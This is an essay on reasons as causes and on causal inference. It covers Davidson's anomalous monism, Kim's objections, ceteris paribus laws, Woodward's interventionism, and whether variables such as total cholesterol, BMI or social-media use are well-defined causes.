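*Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. On their view, "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not name a cause of his kneeling. A. I. Melden discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. The driver's intention explains the movement by identifying it as a signal. Melden argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, but nobody can describe an intention to signal without mentioning signalling. Peter Winch applied similar ideas to whole societies in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He thought that social scientists understand people by grasping the rules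 and concepts those people live by, and that observing regularities cannot replace this understanding.

The philosopher Donald Davidson replied in 1963 that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, but not for that reason. Suppose the worker wants both to lie down and to avoid a colleague who arrives at half past three. Either desire would make sense of her leaving at three. If she left to avoid the colleague, "she left because she wanted to lie down" is false, even though she wanted to lie down and did leave. Davidson argued that the best account of the difference is that one desire caused her to leave and the other did not.

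He also had an answer to Melden. Logical connections hold between descriptions, but events cause each other however we describe them. If a short circuit caused a fire, we can call the short circuit "the cause of the fire". The sentence "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is then true by logic alone, but the short circuit still caused the fire.

Davidson later showed that a reason can cause a movement without being the agent's reason for it. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The wish unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip and the other man falls, but the climber doesn't drop him on purpose. A reason must therefore cause an action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could state exactly which ways are right.

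The philosopher Scott Sehon has since defended a non-causal view, which Stoutland examines in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* (2007). Sehon explains an action by the goal the agent was pursuing. To find out which of her two goals the worker was pursuing, he would ask what she would have done if they had conflicted, for example whether she would still have left if the only way out had led past the colleague. Sehon holds that the answer depends on what makes the most rational sense of her behaviour, not on causes.

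Stoutland objects that many reasons aren't goals. Someone who waves back at a friend is responding to a wave, and need not be trying to bring anything about. Sehon's test also looks like a test for causes. If changing what the worker expected to find on the stairs would have changed whether she left, then by Woodward's standard her expectation was a cause of what she did. Sehon can decline to call it a cause, but he still relies on the kind of counterfactual that others call causal. Stoutland himself thinks that everyday explanations of action are often causal even though no strict law lies behind them, whereas Davidson thought there was always such a law.

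### Davidson's three principles

Davidson argued in *Mental Events* (1970) that mental events can be causes even though there are no strict laws about them. He started from three principles that seem to conflict.

According to the principle of causal interaction, some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones. When a lookout notices a ship approaching, the ship causes him to believe it is there. If he then decides to sound the alarm, his decision causes his hand to move.

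According to the principle of the nomological character of causality, any two events related as cause and effect fall under a strict law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that a strict law includes every condition that could prevent the effect. Such a law can still be probabilistic, but if all its conditions hold and the effect does not occur, the only explanation is chance.

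According to the anomalism of the mental, there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

The conflict arises when the worker's decision to leave causes her to stand up. A strict law must cover the two events, so there seems to be a strict law about decisions. Davidson's solution was that events fall under laws only under certain descriptions. In an example he had given in 1963, a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, but nobody would look for a law relating events on page 5 to events on page 13. Similarly, a strict law may cover the worker's decision and her standing up without using the word "decision" or any equivalent.

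Davidson concluded from this that any mental event that causes a physical one is itself physical. A strict law covers the two events under some description. No strict law uses mental terms, so this one must use physical terms, because he thought that only physics promises a closed system in which nothing from outside can interfere. The mental event therefore has a physical description, which makes it a physical event. He called this view anomalous monism. It is monism because there is only one kind of event, and anomalous because mental descriptions don't fit into strict laws.

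Earlier philosophers expected to show that mental events are brain events by discovering laws that link the two, for example that pain always accompanies a certain kind of brain process. Davidson drew the same conclusion from the absence of such laws. He identified each particular mental event with some physical event, without claiming that all desires to go home have anything physical in common.

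Davidson's argument is about beliefs, desires, intentions and other states that have content, such as the belief that the train leaves at four. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it doesn't cover pains and tickles, because they can't be consistent or inconsistent with anything. By the same reasoning, it doesn't cover being short of sleep, so if researchers found a strict law relating hours awake to reaction times, the argument would give them no reason to doubt it.

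### Why more research would not produce strict laws

We can often improve a rough generalisation by adding conditions. "Water boils at 100 degrees" becomes more accurate when we specify the air pressure and the purity of the water, which we can do in the same physical vocabulary. Davidson called generalisations of this kind homonomic. He called a generalisation heteronomic if we can make it precise only by changing to a different vocabulary. "Windows break when rocks hit them" is heteronomic because a precise law would describe forces and the structure of glass, without using the word "window".

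Donald Davidson thought that generalisations linking beliefs and desires to physical events are heteronomic, meaning that they can be made precise only in a different vocabulary. One sign of this is that philosophers have failed to define beliefs in terms of behaviour. We might say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he says "yes" when someone asks him whether there is. This definition works only if he understands English, speaks intentionally and takes the sounds he heard as a question. Each condition we add brings in another mental term.

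Davidson explained this pattern by comparing belief with length. We can assign lengths to objects only if the relation "longer than", written $L$, obeys the rule

$$L(x, y) \land L(y, z) \rightarrow L(x, z)$$

Part of what we mean by length is that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If someone reported three rods that broke this rule, we would suspect the measurements or decide that the rods were not rigid. Davidson argued that rationality is part of what we mean by belief and desire in a similar way, because we can attribute them only to someone whose attitudes form a reasonably coherent pattern. Physicists can describe the things they study without having to find them rational.

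This would rule out a strict law linking brain states to mental states. Neuroscientists might discover a brain state that has so far always accompanied wanting to go home. One afternoon the worker is in that state, but she turns down a lift, volunteers for overtime and says she is enjoying herself. On Davidson's view, we have to consider the whole pattern, and may well conclude that she doesn't want to go home. If we decided by the brain scan alone, we would be changing what we mean by wanting. Laws that relate mental events only to each other can't be strict either, because a blow to the head can interrupt any train of thought, and a purely mental law would not include such physical events.

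Davidson admitted that none of this amounts to a proof. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim tried to tighten the argument in 1985. Let $M_1$ be believing that it is raining and that rain makes the streets wet, and let $M_2$ be believing that the streets are wet. If rationality is part of what belief means, then $M_1 \rightarrow M_2$ is a necessary truth. Now suppose that strict laws tie each of these to a brain state:

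$$M_1 \leftrightarrow P_1, \qquad M_2 \leftrightarrow P_2$$

We could then derive $M_1 \rightarrow M_2$ from a physical law, $P_1 \rightarrow P_2$, which might have been different. The connection between the beliefs would depend on how brains happen to work and would no longer be a requirement of rationality. Kim concluded that Davidson has to reject the strict laws. But people sometimes fail to draw obvious conclusions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kim treats $M_1 \rightarrow M_2$ as having no exceptions, whereas Davidson held that every law in mental terms has exceptions.

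Other versions of the argument don't separate psychology from the rest of science. A strict psychological law would need an enormous number of conditions, but so would a strict law about when a match lights. Davidson himself supposed that most practical knowledge, and most science, is heteronomic. Psychologists probably won't find strict laws about beliefs and desires, but biologists and geologists may be in a similar position.

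The principle that every cause needs a strict law is also open to doubt. Davidson assumed it in 1970, but later argued that we need laws to tell real changes in an object from changes in how we describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws with exceptions could serve that purpose. It adds that nobody seems to know any strict laws that predict events, and that scientists have done well without them.

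### Does the desire make a difference?

Critics soon objected that Davidson had kept mental events as causes but made their mental properties irrelevant to their effects. In 1982 the philosopher Ted Honderich gave the example of green French pears on a set of scales. The pears move the pointer to two pounds because of their weight, and their being green and French makes no difference. Similarly, if the strict law behind the worker's departure is purely physical, her desire to go home seems to have caused it only through its physical properties, and the fact that it was a desire to go home would matter no more than the colour of the pears.

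Davidson replied in 1993 that events cause other events, and that it makes no sense to add that they do so by virtue of one property or another. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because critics can still ask why an explanation should mention the desire if the physical description of the event already explains what happened.

One of his answers relied on supervenience, the principle that two events can't differ mentally without differing physically. If the worker had not wanted to go home, something physical about her would have been different, and might have had different effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this reverses the dependence, since the physical difference is supposed to account for the mental one. A shadow can't change shape unless the object, the light or the surface changes, but that doesn't mean the shadow affects any of them.

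Kim argued more generally that an event with a sufficient physical explanation cannot also have an independent mental one. Davidson answered that the two explain different things. A physiologist may be able to explain why a woman's hand went up, but to understand why she *waved* we need to know that she wanted to greet a friend. This is convincing for actions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it doesn't cover cases in which a mental event explains a physical one, as when a patient's belief in a sham treatment relieves pain or stress. Researchers who study such effects cite the belief to explain what happened to the body.

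A more useful answer for psychologists is that Davidson rejected only *strict* laws about the mind. He accepted generalisations with exceptions, both among mental events and between mental and physical ones. If such generalisations are enough to support an explanation, desires can explain actions.

### Other things being equal

A ceteris paribus law is a generalisation that holds "other things being equal". The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that psychologists should be content with such laws, because every science except basic physics depends on them. One of his examples was that a meandering river erodes its outer bank. It won't if the river freezes or someone builds a concrete wall along the bank. Geologists still explain the shapes of valleys by erosion, even though they can't list all such exceptions in geological terms, since some involve weather or builders.

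"People who want to go home leave early, other things being equal" may mean only that they leave early unless they don't. If we could list everything that might interfere, we could replace the qualification with that list and have a strict law. Without such a list, the claim seems to fit any observation. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer (1991) doubted that such sentences express any definite proposition, and John Earman and John Roberts (1999) denied that the special sciences need laws qualified in this way.

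Fodor answered Schiffer by appealing to a lower-level science. He argued that each time someone wants to go home, the desire takes a particular form in the brain, which, together with further conditions described in neuroscientific terms, would normally guarantee the effect. This may be true, but nobody knows what those conditions are, so it doesn't help anyone test the psychological law.

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) proposed a rule that researchers could use. They held that a ceteris paribus law is acceptable only if an independent factor explains each exception, and that an independent factor must also explain something besides the exception. If the worker wants to go home but stays because of a rail strike, the strike also explains the empty platforms and the crowded buses. If someone says that a hidden reluctance kept her at her desk, and the only evidence of the reluctance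 is that she stayed, the reluctance is not an independent factor and cannot excuse the exception.

The rule rejects many bad excuses, but it also allows some absurd laws. Earman and Roberts considered "other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity". Whenever a sphere doesn't conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other facts, such as how the sphere responds to heat. The claim therefore satisfies the independence requirement. But being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity, since a copper ball would still conduct if we hammered it into a cube.

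Earman and Roberts preferred to replace such laws with statistical claims about a stated population, for instance that two variables are correlated within every subgroup that is alike in certain other respects. The invented firm checked for this kind of correlation when it compared tired and rested workers separately among parents and among everyone else. Such a claim is definite, and records can show that it is false. But we can't infer from a correlation alone what would happen if someone changed one of the variables.

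A ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") law is therefore not always vague. It makes some results unlikely if psychologists say in advance what would count as interference and how they would detect it. If they decide this only after seeing the results, the qualification allows the post-hoc precision that Frankenhuis and colleagues described.

### Invariance instead of laws

The copper ball suggests that these accounts lack something, and that this is a more basic problem than exceptions. A well-known objection to the covering-law model points to the same gap. Given the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the length of its shadow. Both deductions satisfy the model, but only the first explains anything. Making the pole taller would lengthen its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by waiting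 until evening would not change the pole's height.

On Woodward's alternative, an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if the cause had been different. The relation between them has to hold under interventions, meaning changes to the cause that affect the outcome only through that cause. It doesn't have to hold under all of them. The force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance,

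$$F = kx$$

but only up to a point, since a hard enough pull will deform the spring. Its failure beyond that point doesn't stop the equation from explaining why a particular weight stretched the spring by two centimetres. Invariance is Woodward's other name for this kind of stability.

Woodward thinks philosophers who looked for causes sufficient for their effects were partly right, because we value causal relations that hold in many circumstances. But hardly any cause in everyday life or in the biomedical and behavioural sciences is sufficient on its own. Smoking leads to lung cancer only if other things also go wrong, such as the body failing to repair damaged DNA. If only sufficient causes could explain their effects, medicine would have very few explanations, just as a science of mind would.

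Knowing how a cause works can help researchers judge where a causal relation will hold. Woodward considers the relation between poverty and mental illness in children. Suppose that more money helps because it gives parents more time to supervise their children. A cash grant should then improve the children's mental health, but the same increase in income should not if both parents had to work longer hours to earn it.

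A claim of this kind about the office might be that, on days without a deadline, each hour of lost sleep, up to four, makes call-centre workers about six percentage points more likely to leave before five. Someone who has been awake for two days may not fit the pattern, but the claim doesn't cover that case. The claim would be wrong if three hours of lost sleep made no difference to call-centre workers on a day without a deadline. Researchers seldom know at the start all the conditions under which a claim holds, but they can say which ones they have tested and learn more by testing others.

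Woodward sets no minimum for the range of conditions over which a causal generalization must hold, but he warns that a purely local result can be uninteresting and hard to interpret. Psychologists can therefore specify a generalization's range precisely even when it is narrow, but they need both precision and a wide range to explain much.

### Is this an answer to Davidson?

Davidson and Woodward disagree less than it might seem about the explanations psychologists give. The philosopher John Campbell, who applies Woodward's approach to psychology, discusses the claim that believing one is pregnant causes people to stop smoking. He takes Davidson to rule out general explanations of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this misreads Davidson, who objected only to strict laws, and the claim about smoking obviously has exceptions.

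Davidson and Woodward disagree about whether a causal relation needs a strict law behind it. Woodward's account makes no use of such a law, and if none is needed, Davidson's argument that mental events are physical loses one of its premises. But Woodward hasn't shown that the laws don't exist. A strict physical law might lie behind every causal relation, even if nobody needs to know it to test a causal claim or explain an event. Woodward therefore explains what psychologists need in order to do these things, but leaves open Davidson's question of how mental events fit into the physical world.

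Davidson's view of rationality still poses a problem for experiments. To test whether wanting to go home makes people leave, researchers need to measure that desire independently of whether people leave. But if we attribute desires partly to make sense of what people do, leaving is itself evidence of the desire.

Experimenters can get round some of this by changing what people are told. Suppose the firm tells a random half of its workers that the last train leaves at four, and tells the rest that it leaves at six. It then asks everyone when they think the last train goes, and uses the door records to see when they leave work. This gives the firm separate evidence of belief and behaviour, and a difference between the groups would support a causal claim without any law of the mind. The firm would still have to check that the message changed only beliefs about the train, because news of a four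 o'clock train might also make people anxious or annoyed with the firm.

### The pigeon that pecked at red

A less detailed explanation can be better than a more detailed one, so a neural explanation is not better than a mental one merely because it is more detailed. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave an example in *Mental Causation* (1992). A pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Scarlet is a shade of red, so we could say that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was scarlet, or because it was red. The following table compares what each explanation would lead us to expect if the triangle had been another colour.

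| Colour of the triangle | What the pigeon does | Expected if scarlet is what matters | Expected if red is what matters | Expected if any colour will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Pecks | Pecks | Pecks | Pecks |
| Crimson | Pecks | Doesn't peck | Pecks | Pecks |
| Blue | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck | Pecks |

Yablo concluded that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include what made the difference and leave out what did not. "Scarlet" is too specific and "coloured" is not specific enough. The scarlet colour still caused the pecking, at least on Woodward's account, since changing the triangle from scarlet to blue would have prevented it. But someone who heard only that explanation might wrongly expect the pigeon to ignore crimson.

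The worker's desire to go home also took some particular form in her brain. If she would still have left had the desire taken a slightly different form, then the desire is like the red and the brain state is like the scarlet. This is a better reply to Kim than Davidson's, because the triangle's being red isn't independent of its being scarlet, and nobody thinks that one has to exclude the other as a cause. The reply assumes that desires relate to brain states roughly as colours relate to their shades, which some philosophers dispute.

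Proportionality sometimes favours the more detailed description. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, "scarlet" would have been the better explanation. If workers with the same desire left or stayed depending on differences in their brains, "she wanted to go home" would leave out part of the explanation. How much detail we need also depends on which effect we want to explain. Details of the worker's brain may well have determined which foot she put through the door first, even if they made no difference to whether she left before five.

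## What must be specified before "X causes Y" has a definite answer?

"Red" worked well as the cause of the pigeon's pecking because every shade of red had the same effect. Suppose a different pigeon pecks at scarlet triangles and backs away from crimson ones. Then the question "What will this pigeon do if we paint the triangle red?" has no single answer, because the answer depends on the shade and the question doesn't mention one. This would be true even if we had recorded everything the pigeon did when shown a million triangles.

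Many variables that scientists treat as causes may be like red for the second pigeon. Better data won't help with them until someone says more exactly what is supposed to change.

### Raising total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with cholesterol. A person's total cholesterol has two main components, LDL and HDL. In their hypothetical example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that each extra unit of LDL adds 3 cases of heart disease per 10,000 people and each extra unit of HDL removes 2:

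$$\text{change in cases} = 3\,\Delta\text{LDL} - 2\,\Delta\text{HDL}$$

There are many ways to raise total cholesterol by 10.

| How the total rises by 10 | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in cases per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDL only | +10 | 0 | +30 |
| HDL only | 0 | +10 | −20 |
| Half from each | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| LDL rises and HDL falls | +20 | −10 | +80 |

The question "What does raising total cholesterol by 10 do to heart disease?" has no answer here, even though we know both causal effects exactly and neither chance nor confounding is involved.

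Spirtes and Scheines give an example with made-up figures, in which HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either low or high. Total cholesterol is "medium" when one is high and the other is low. The risk of heart disease is then 10 per cent if HDL is high and 80 per cent if LDL is high. In the whole population, 48 per cent have heart disease, so setting someone's total cholesterol to medium could help or harm her a lot, depending on which kind is high. Complete medical records would show heart disease in 61 per cent of people with medium cholesterol, but that number depends on what share of them have high LDL rather than high HDL.

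A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the researchers used a drug that left people with high HDL and low LDL, they would find a risk of 10 per cent. They couldn't tell from their results that another drug could produce the same total and a risk of 80 per cent. Spirtes and Scheines think it misleading to report such a figure as the effect of medium cholesterol. Researchers who know only the total should give the whole range of possible effects, or admit that they can't tell.

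If we treat HDL as a confounder and hold it fixed, the only way left to raise total cholesterol is to raise LDL, as the philosopher Zili Dong points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. We would then learn the effect of raising LDL without answering the question about total cholesterol.

Variables that combine several things don't always have this fault. In a second example from Spirtes and Scheines, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and everyone with a medium total has a 30 per cent risk. Total cholesterol is therefore a well-defined cause of heart disease, meaning that every way of setting it to a given value has the same effect. But it is not a well-defined cause of another disease in the example, which affects 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of people with low HDL. Researchers therefore have to check separately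 for each outcome whether a variable is well defined.

### The consistency condition

Statisticians who work with potential outcomes rule out this ambiguity by assuming consistency, the condition that was doubtful for tired office workers. For a person $i$ with treatment $A_i$, outcome $Y_i$ and potential outcomes $Y_i(a)$, consistency requires that

$$\text{if } A_i = a, \text{ then } Y_i = Y_i(a)$$

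This looks too obvious to need stating. If a woman took an aspirin and her headache went away, then her headache goes away if she takes an aspirin. The catch is that $Y_i(a)$ has to be a single outcome. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, explain that researchers usually assume a treatment has only one version for exactly this reason. A weaker assumption also works. If $k$ and $k'$ are any two versions of the treatment, it is enough that

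$$Y_i(a, k) = Y_i(a, k')$$

Statisticians call this treatment-variation irrelevance. The treatment may come in many versions, provided that the differences between them don't affect the outcome.

Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes a man called Zeus who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. In one universe he gains the weight by exercising less and dies of a heart attack at 49. In another he gains it by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. The question "What would happen to Zeus if he gained 20 kilograms?" therefore has two answers, even though it specifies the man and the exact weight gain.

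The same problem can affect a randomised experiment with a written protocol. Hernán and Robins imagine two trials of an operation in identical populations, using the same protocol, which doesn't say how to match patients with surgeons. In the first trial, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the second, the hospital ignores risk when it assigns surgeons, and many high-risk patients die after inexperienced surgeons operate on them. Both trials assigned patients to the operation at random, so confounding can't explain the difference in deaths, which arises because "the operation" was a different treatment in each trial.

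Researchers don't need to specify every detail of a cause, which would be impossible anyway. A study of jogging doesn't have to say whether people run round the park clockwise, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference to their health. Hernán and Robins admit that the experts could be wrong, and that there is no test for having specified enough. Researchers have to rely on what they already know about the subject, so definite causal questions are harder to pose in a young science, where people know less about which details matter.

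### Choosing a variable

Dong gives a more general account of when a variable is fit to serve as a cause. It starts from Woodward's idea of an intervention, a change to $X$ that affects $Y$ only through $X$. Researchers may use $X$ as a cause of $Y$ in a particular study if two conditions hold. First, the effect of $X$ on $Y$ must be reasonably determinate under every conceivable intervention, whether or not anyone could carry it out. Second, the researchers must be able to work out that effect from the changes in $X$ that they can produce or observe.

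Total cholesterol fails the first of these conditions in the invented example. Dong calls it a heterogeneous variable because the same value can take forms with different effects. A variable can also be heterogeneous because its effect depends on the surroundings. Ecosystems with more species tend to be more stable, but two habitats with the same number of species can differ in stability because their species interact differently. An ecologist could reduce this problem by comparing only habitats with similar interactions.

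Heterogeneity is a matter of degree, and Dong doesn't recommend always choosing the most detailed variable. A coarse variable is often easier to measure and covers more cases. Economists have used years of schooling as a variable for decades, although a year at one university is not the same treatment as a year at another. Whether a coarse variable is good enough depends on how much the effect would vary between versions of the treatment, and whether that variation matters for the purpose at hand.

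### Does obesity shorten life?

In 2008 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the question of whether obesity causes death is ill-defined until someone names an intervention. Most studies of obesity and death compare people by body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). Hernán and Taubman pointed out that two ways of bringing the same person to the same BMI might leave her with different chances of dying. They expected fewer deaths in a trial that reduced obesity through exercise than in one that reduced it through diet. They therefore recommended that researchers who want to inform policy study exercise, diet and other behaviour that people can change.

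Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that they had confused obesity with the means of changing it. Exercise has its own effects on the heart, so a trial of exercise doesn't measure the effect of obesity alone. That fault in the trial doesn't stop obesity from having an effect. In his notation, do(obesity = $x$) stands for the smallest change that would make someone obese to degree $x$ and leave everything else as it was. No doctor can make such a change, but Pearl imagines that "Lady Nature" could, for example by adding 1 per cent to the fat in a particular muscle.

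Pearl's best example is tyre pressure, which we can change only by changing the amount of air, its temperature or the volume of the tyre. Each of these changes may have side effects, but it still makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Pearl argues that if a variable had no definite effect whenever the result depended on how we changed it, blood pressure would have no definite effect on any organ, and doctors would have little reason to measure it.

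He also denies that consistency is an assumption. In his framework, and in the philosopher David Lewis's, it is a theorem that follows from the meaning of a counterfactual. If a condition already holds, then what would happen if it held is what does happen. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) still lists this as a matter of debate among statisticians. But the theorem can't settle the dispute about obesity, because a BMI of 32 could still be one condition or many. Pearl calls BMI a coarse proxy and says that a list of several factors would describe obesity better. If those factors have different effects on health, then BMI has the same problem as total cholesterol, because any process that set it to 32, even a natural one, would have to produce a particular combination of them.

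Tyre pressure is different because physicists know that a given pressure pushes on the rubber in the same way however it came about. Physiologists would have to determine whether the same is true of body fat, and Dong treats this as the central question. Trials of diet and exercise could disagree because obesity itself has no uniform effect, or merely because the trials are fat-handed, meaning that they change other things besides obesity. Hernán and Taubman showed only that the trials are likely to be fat-handed.

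We can sometimes correct for side effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exercise programme and a diet each reduce a group's BMI from 35 to 30, and that the exercise prevents 30 deaths per 10,000 people while the diet prevents 20. Suppose also that other studies, of people whose weight stayed the same, show that this much exercise prevents 10 deaths per 10,000 by itself. If the effects add up and the diet has no side effects, the fall in BMI prevented 20 deaths per 10,000 in both trials. Researchers would have reason to suspect that BMI lumps together different conditions if the two figures still disagreed after they had corrected for every side effect they could find.

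Researchers have continued to estimate the effect of BMI. *BMI and Mortality in UK Biobank* uses Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited genetic variants as if they were assigned at random. It reports that higher BMI increases the risk of death overall, and of death from cardiovascular disease and various cancers. This is good evidence that carrying more weight for genetic reasons is dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to a 50-year-old who lost 20 kilograms through surgery, because inheriting a tendency to a lower weight and having an operation are different ways of being thinner.

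Much of the disagreement arises because people want the answer for different purposes. A health minister choosing between a sports programme and a tax on sugary drinks needs to know the effects of those policies, including side effects. A scientist who wants to explain why a population is dying younger may do better to cite obesity, which can result from many kinds of behaviour. Neither can get a definite answer by comparing BMI groups without specifying what the comparison represents.

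### Causes that nobody can change

Holland summed up a stricter view in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". He held that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes. A drug or a lesson qualifies, but a person's race or sex doesn't, because it is an attribute of the person and nobody can change it while keeping everything else about her the same.

Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, argue against the version of this view that limits causes to what humans can feasibly change. That version would rule out the moon as a cause of the tides. It would also make what counts as a cause depend on what we can currently do, yet doctors considered high cholesterol a cause of cardiovascular disease long before they had statins to treat it effectively. Hernán and Robins now accept much of this. They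 say that an intervention can be well enough defined even if nobody can carry it out, and give the example of genetic variants, whose effects on disease researchers could sensibly study before anyone could edit a gene.

Dong argues that the difficulty with race is deciding what would count as changing it, rather than whether changing it is feasible. To some people it would mean changing a person's genes, though probably no set of genes marks out a race. To others it would mean changing her upbringing or her ancestors as well. These changes would have different effects, so Dong recommends that researchers avoid treating race as a cause unless they can say which change they mean. Sometimes this is easy. In a study of whether employers discriminate, the relevant cause is the race an employer perceives, which researchers can vary by changing the photograph on an application. Hernán and Robins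 make the same point about obesity, whose biological origins may be irrelevant to an employer looking at a picture.

Sex is less contested as a biological category, but Dong suspects that we can't learn some of its effects. We might learn the total effect of sex on which subject students choose, but we can't easily learn what the effect would be without any bias about the sexes, because all our data come from societies with such biases.

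### Does social media harm adolescents' mental health?

The question leaves out details that the answer may depend on. "Social media" covers messaging friends, watching strangers' videos and reading insults, so a teenager's hours of use combine different activities, much as total cholesterol combines different types. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a total can appear to have the opposite effect to each of its parts. Suppose that each daily hour of videos adds 4 points to a teenager's score on a scale of distress, and each hour of messaging adds 1. (These and all later distress scores are invented.) If teenagers who use social media for one hour a day spend it on videos, and those who use it for two hours spend both on messaging, the first group gains 4 points of distress and the second gains 2. A second hour would then seem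 to reduce distress, even though each hour of either activity increases it.

Assigning teenagers to the two groups at random wouldn't remove this illusion, because the groups differ in what they do as well as in how long they do it. Caetano and colleagues call such comparisons incongruent, and looked for them in data on the time children spend on homework, music lessons, sport and similar activities. In some estimates of the effect of extra time on children's skills, incongruent comparisons received at least 30 to 40 per cent of the weight, and leaving them out roughly doubled the estimated effects.

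A teenager also can't cut down on social media without changing something else. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, note that the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24. If she gives up two hours of social media, she may sleep longer, play football or watch television, and these could affect her mood very differently. The age at which she starts may matter too, and some statisticians count different starting times as different versions of a treatment.

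Researchers could deal with all this by describing the change in more detail. They would still have to say who else makes it.

In a deactivation experiment, researchers ask a random half of their volunteers to leave a platform for a few weeks, then compare their mood with that of the volunteers who stayed. If the volunteers live far apart, nearly all the friends of each volunteer who leaves will still be on the platform, and she may miss the group chat where they arrange to meet. If her whole age group left, there would be no group chat to miss, and her friends would have to arrange things some other way.

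Suppose nine in ten teenagers use social media, and their average distress scores would be as follows, with higher scores meaning more distress.

| | Nine in ten of her age group use it | Nobody else in her age group uses it |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | 50 | |
| She doesn't use it | 52 | 40 |

The experiment compares the two figures in the middle column and shows that quitting makes a teenager slightly worse off. But if everyone quit, the average user's distress would fall from 50 to 40, so the experiment doesn't show that social media is good for her.

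Write $Y(u, p)$ for average distress among current users, where $u$ is 1 if the teenager herself uses social media and 0 if she doesn't, and $p$ is the share of her age group who do. The effect of everyone quitting splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{Y(0, 0) - Y(1, 0.9)}_{\text{everyone quits}} = \underbrace{Y(0, 0.9) - Y(1, 0.9)}_{\text{she quits alone}} + \underbrace{Y(0, 0) - Y(0, 0.9)}_{\text{the others quit too}}$$

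With the numbers in the table, this is $-10 = 2 - 12$. The experiment measures only the 2, which is the effect of quitting alone. If the 40 in the table were 55, the experiment would have the same result, but a world without social media would be worse for current users, because the total would be $2 + 3 = 5$. Having a million volunteers would make the estimate of the 2 more precise but give no information about the other term.

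Statisticians would say that the experiment violates the assumption of no interference. The same assumption fails in an office where rested workers cover the phones for tired ones. VanderWeele (2018) offers another way to see the problem, arguing that a hypothetical intervention is ambiguous unless we say enough about the state of the rest of the world. For one teenager's mood, the rest of the world includes what her friends are doing.

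The two questions are easy to mix up because a teenager's use and her friends' use usually go together. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a similar confusion about the weather. Today's temperature predicts tomorrow's, and a thermometer's reading is close to the temperature of the region around it. But warming only the air around the thermometer would have almost no effect on tomorrow's weather, while warming the whole region would change it a lot.

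Pearl's reply about obesity doesn't help here. We can write do($u = 0$) for one teenager or for all of them, and both expressions are definite, but they describe different changes. We have to choose between them whether or not we think causes must be manipulable.

An experiment that assigned whole schools or towns to quit social media would come closer to answering the question about the age group. It could also test the effect of other people's use, by checking whether the mood of pupils who had never used social media changed when everyone around them quit. The experiment would still fall short if pupils had many friends at other schools, or if it ended before they had found new ways to spend their evenings. Surveys can't fill the gap if most teenagers are online in every place they cover. Hernán and Robins describe a similar gap in surgery. How patients fare with surgeons who have done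 at least ten transplants is a definite question, but the researchers' data include no surgeon who has done more than nine.

Hernán and Robins suggest that researchers describe the randomised experiment they would run if they could, called the target trial, and then explain how they use their data to imitate it. For social media, researchers could describe at least two target trials.

| | One teenager quits | The age group quits |
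|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Users aged 13 to 15 from many different places | All 13- to 15-year-olds in 100 towns |
| What changes | She closes her accounts and her friends keep theirs | Everyone in the age group closes their accounts |
| Comparison | She keeps her accounts | Everyone keeps their accounts |
| What researchers assign at random | Individual teenagers | Whole towns |
| Use of the free time | Whatever she chooses | Whatever they choose |
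| Outcome | Her score on a named depression questionnaire after a year | The average score of those who had accounts at the start, on the same questionnaire, after a year |

A parent deciding about one child needs the result of the trial on individuals. A government considering a minimum age would learn more from the trial on towns, but even that isn't quite what it needs, because some teenagers would evade the law. Pearl likewise distinguishes the effect of smoking on cancer from the effect of restricting cigarette advertising.

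Neither trial specifies how the free time is spent. Hernán and Robins note that researchers sometimes leave part of a treatment open on purpose, so that a trial includes whatever people would do in real life. The trial on towns would then have a definite answer for those 100 towns, but the answer might be different in a town where teenagers have nowhere to go in the evening.

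## Can one mental state be changed while the others stay fixed?

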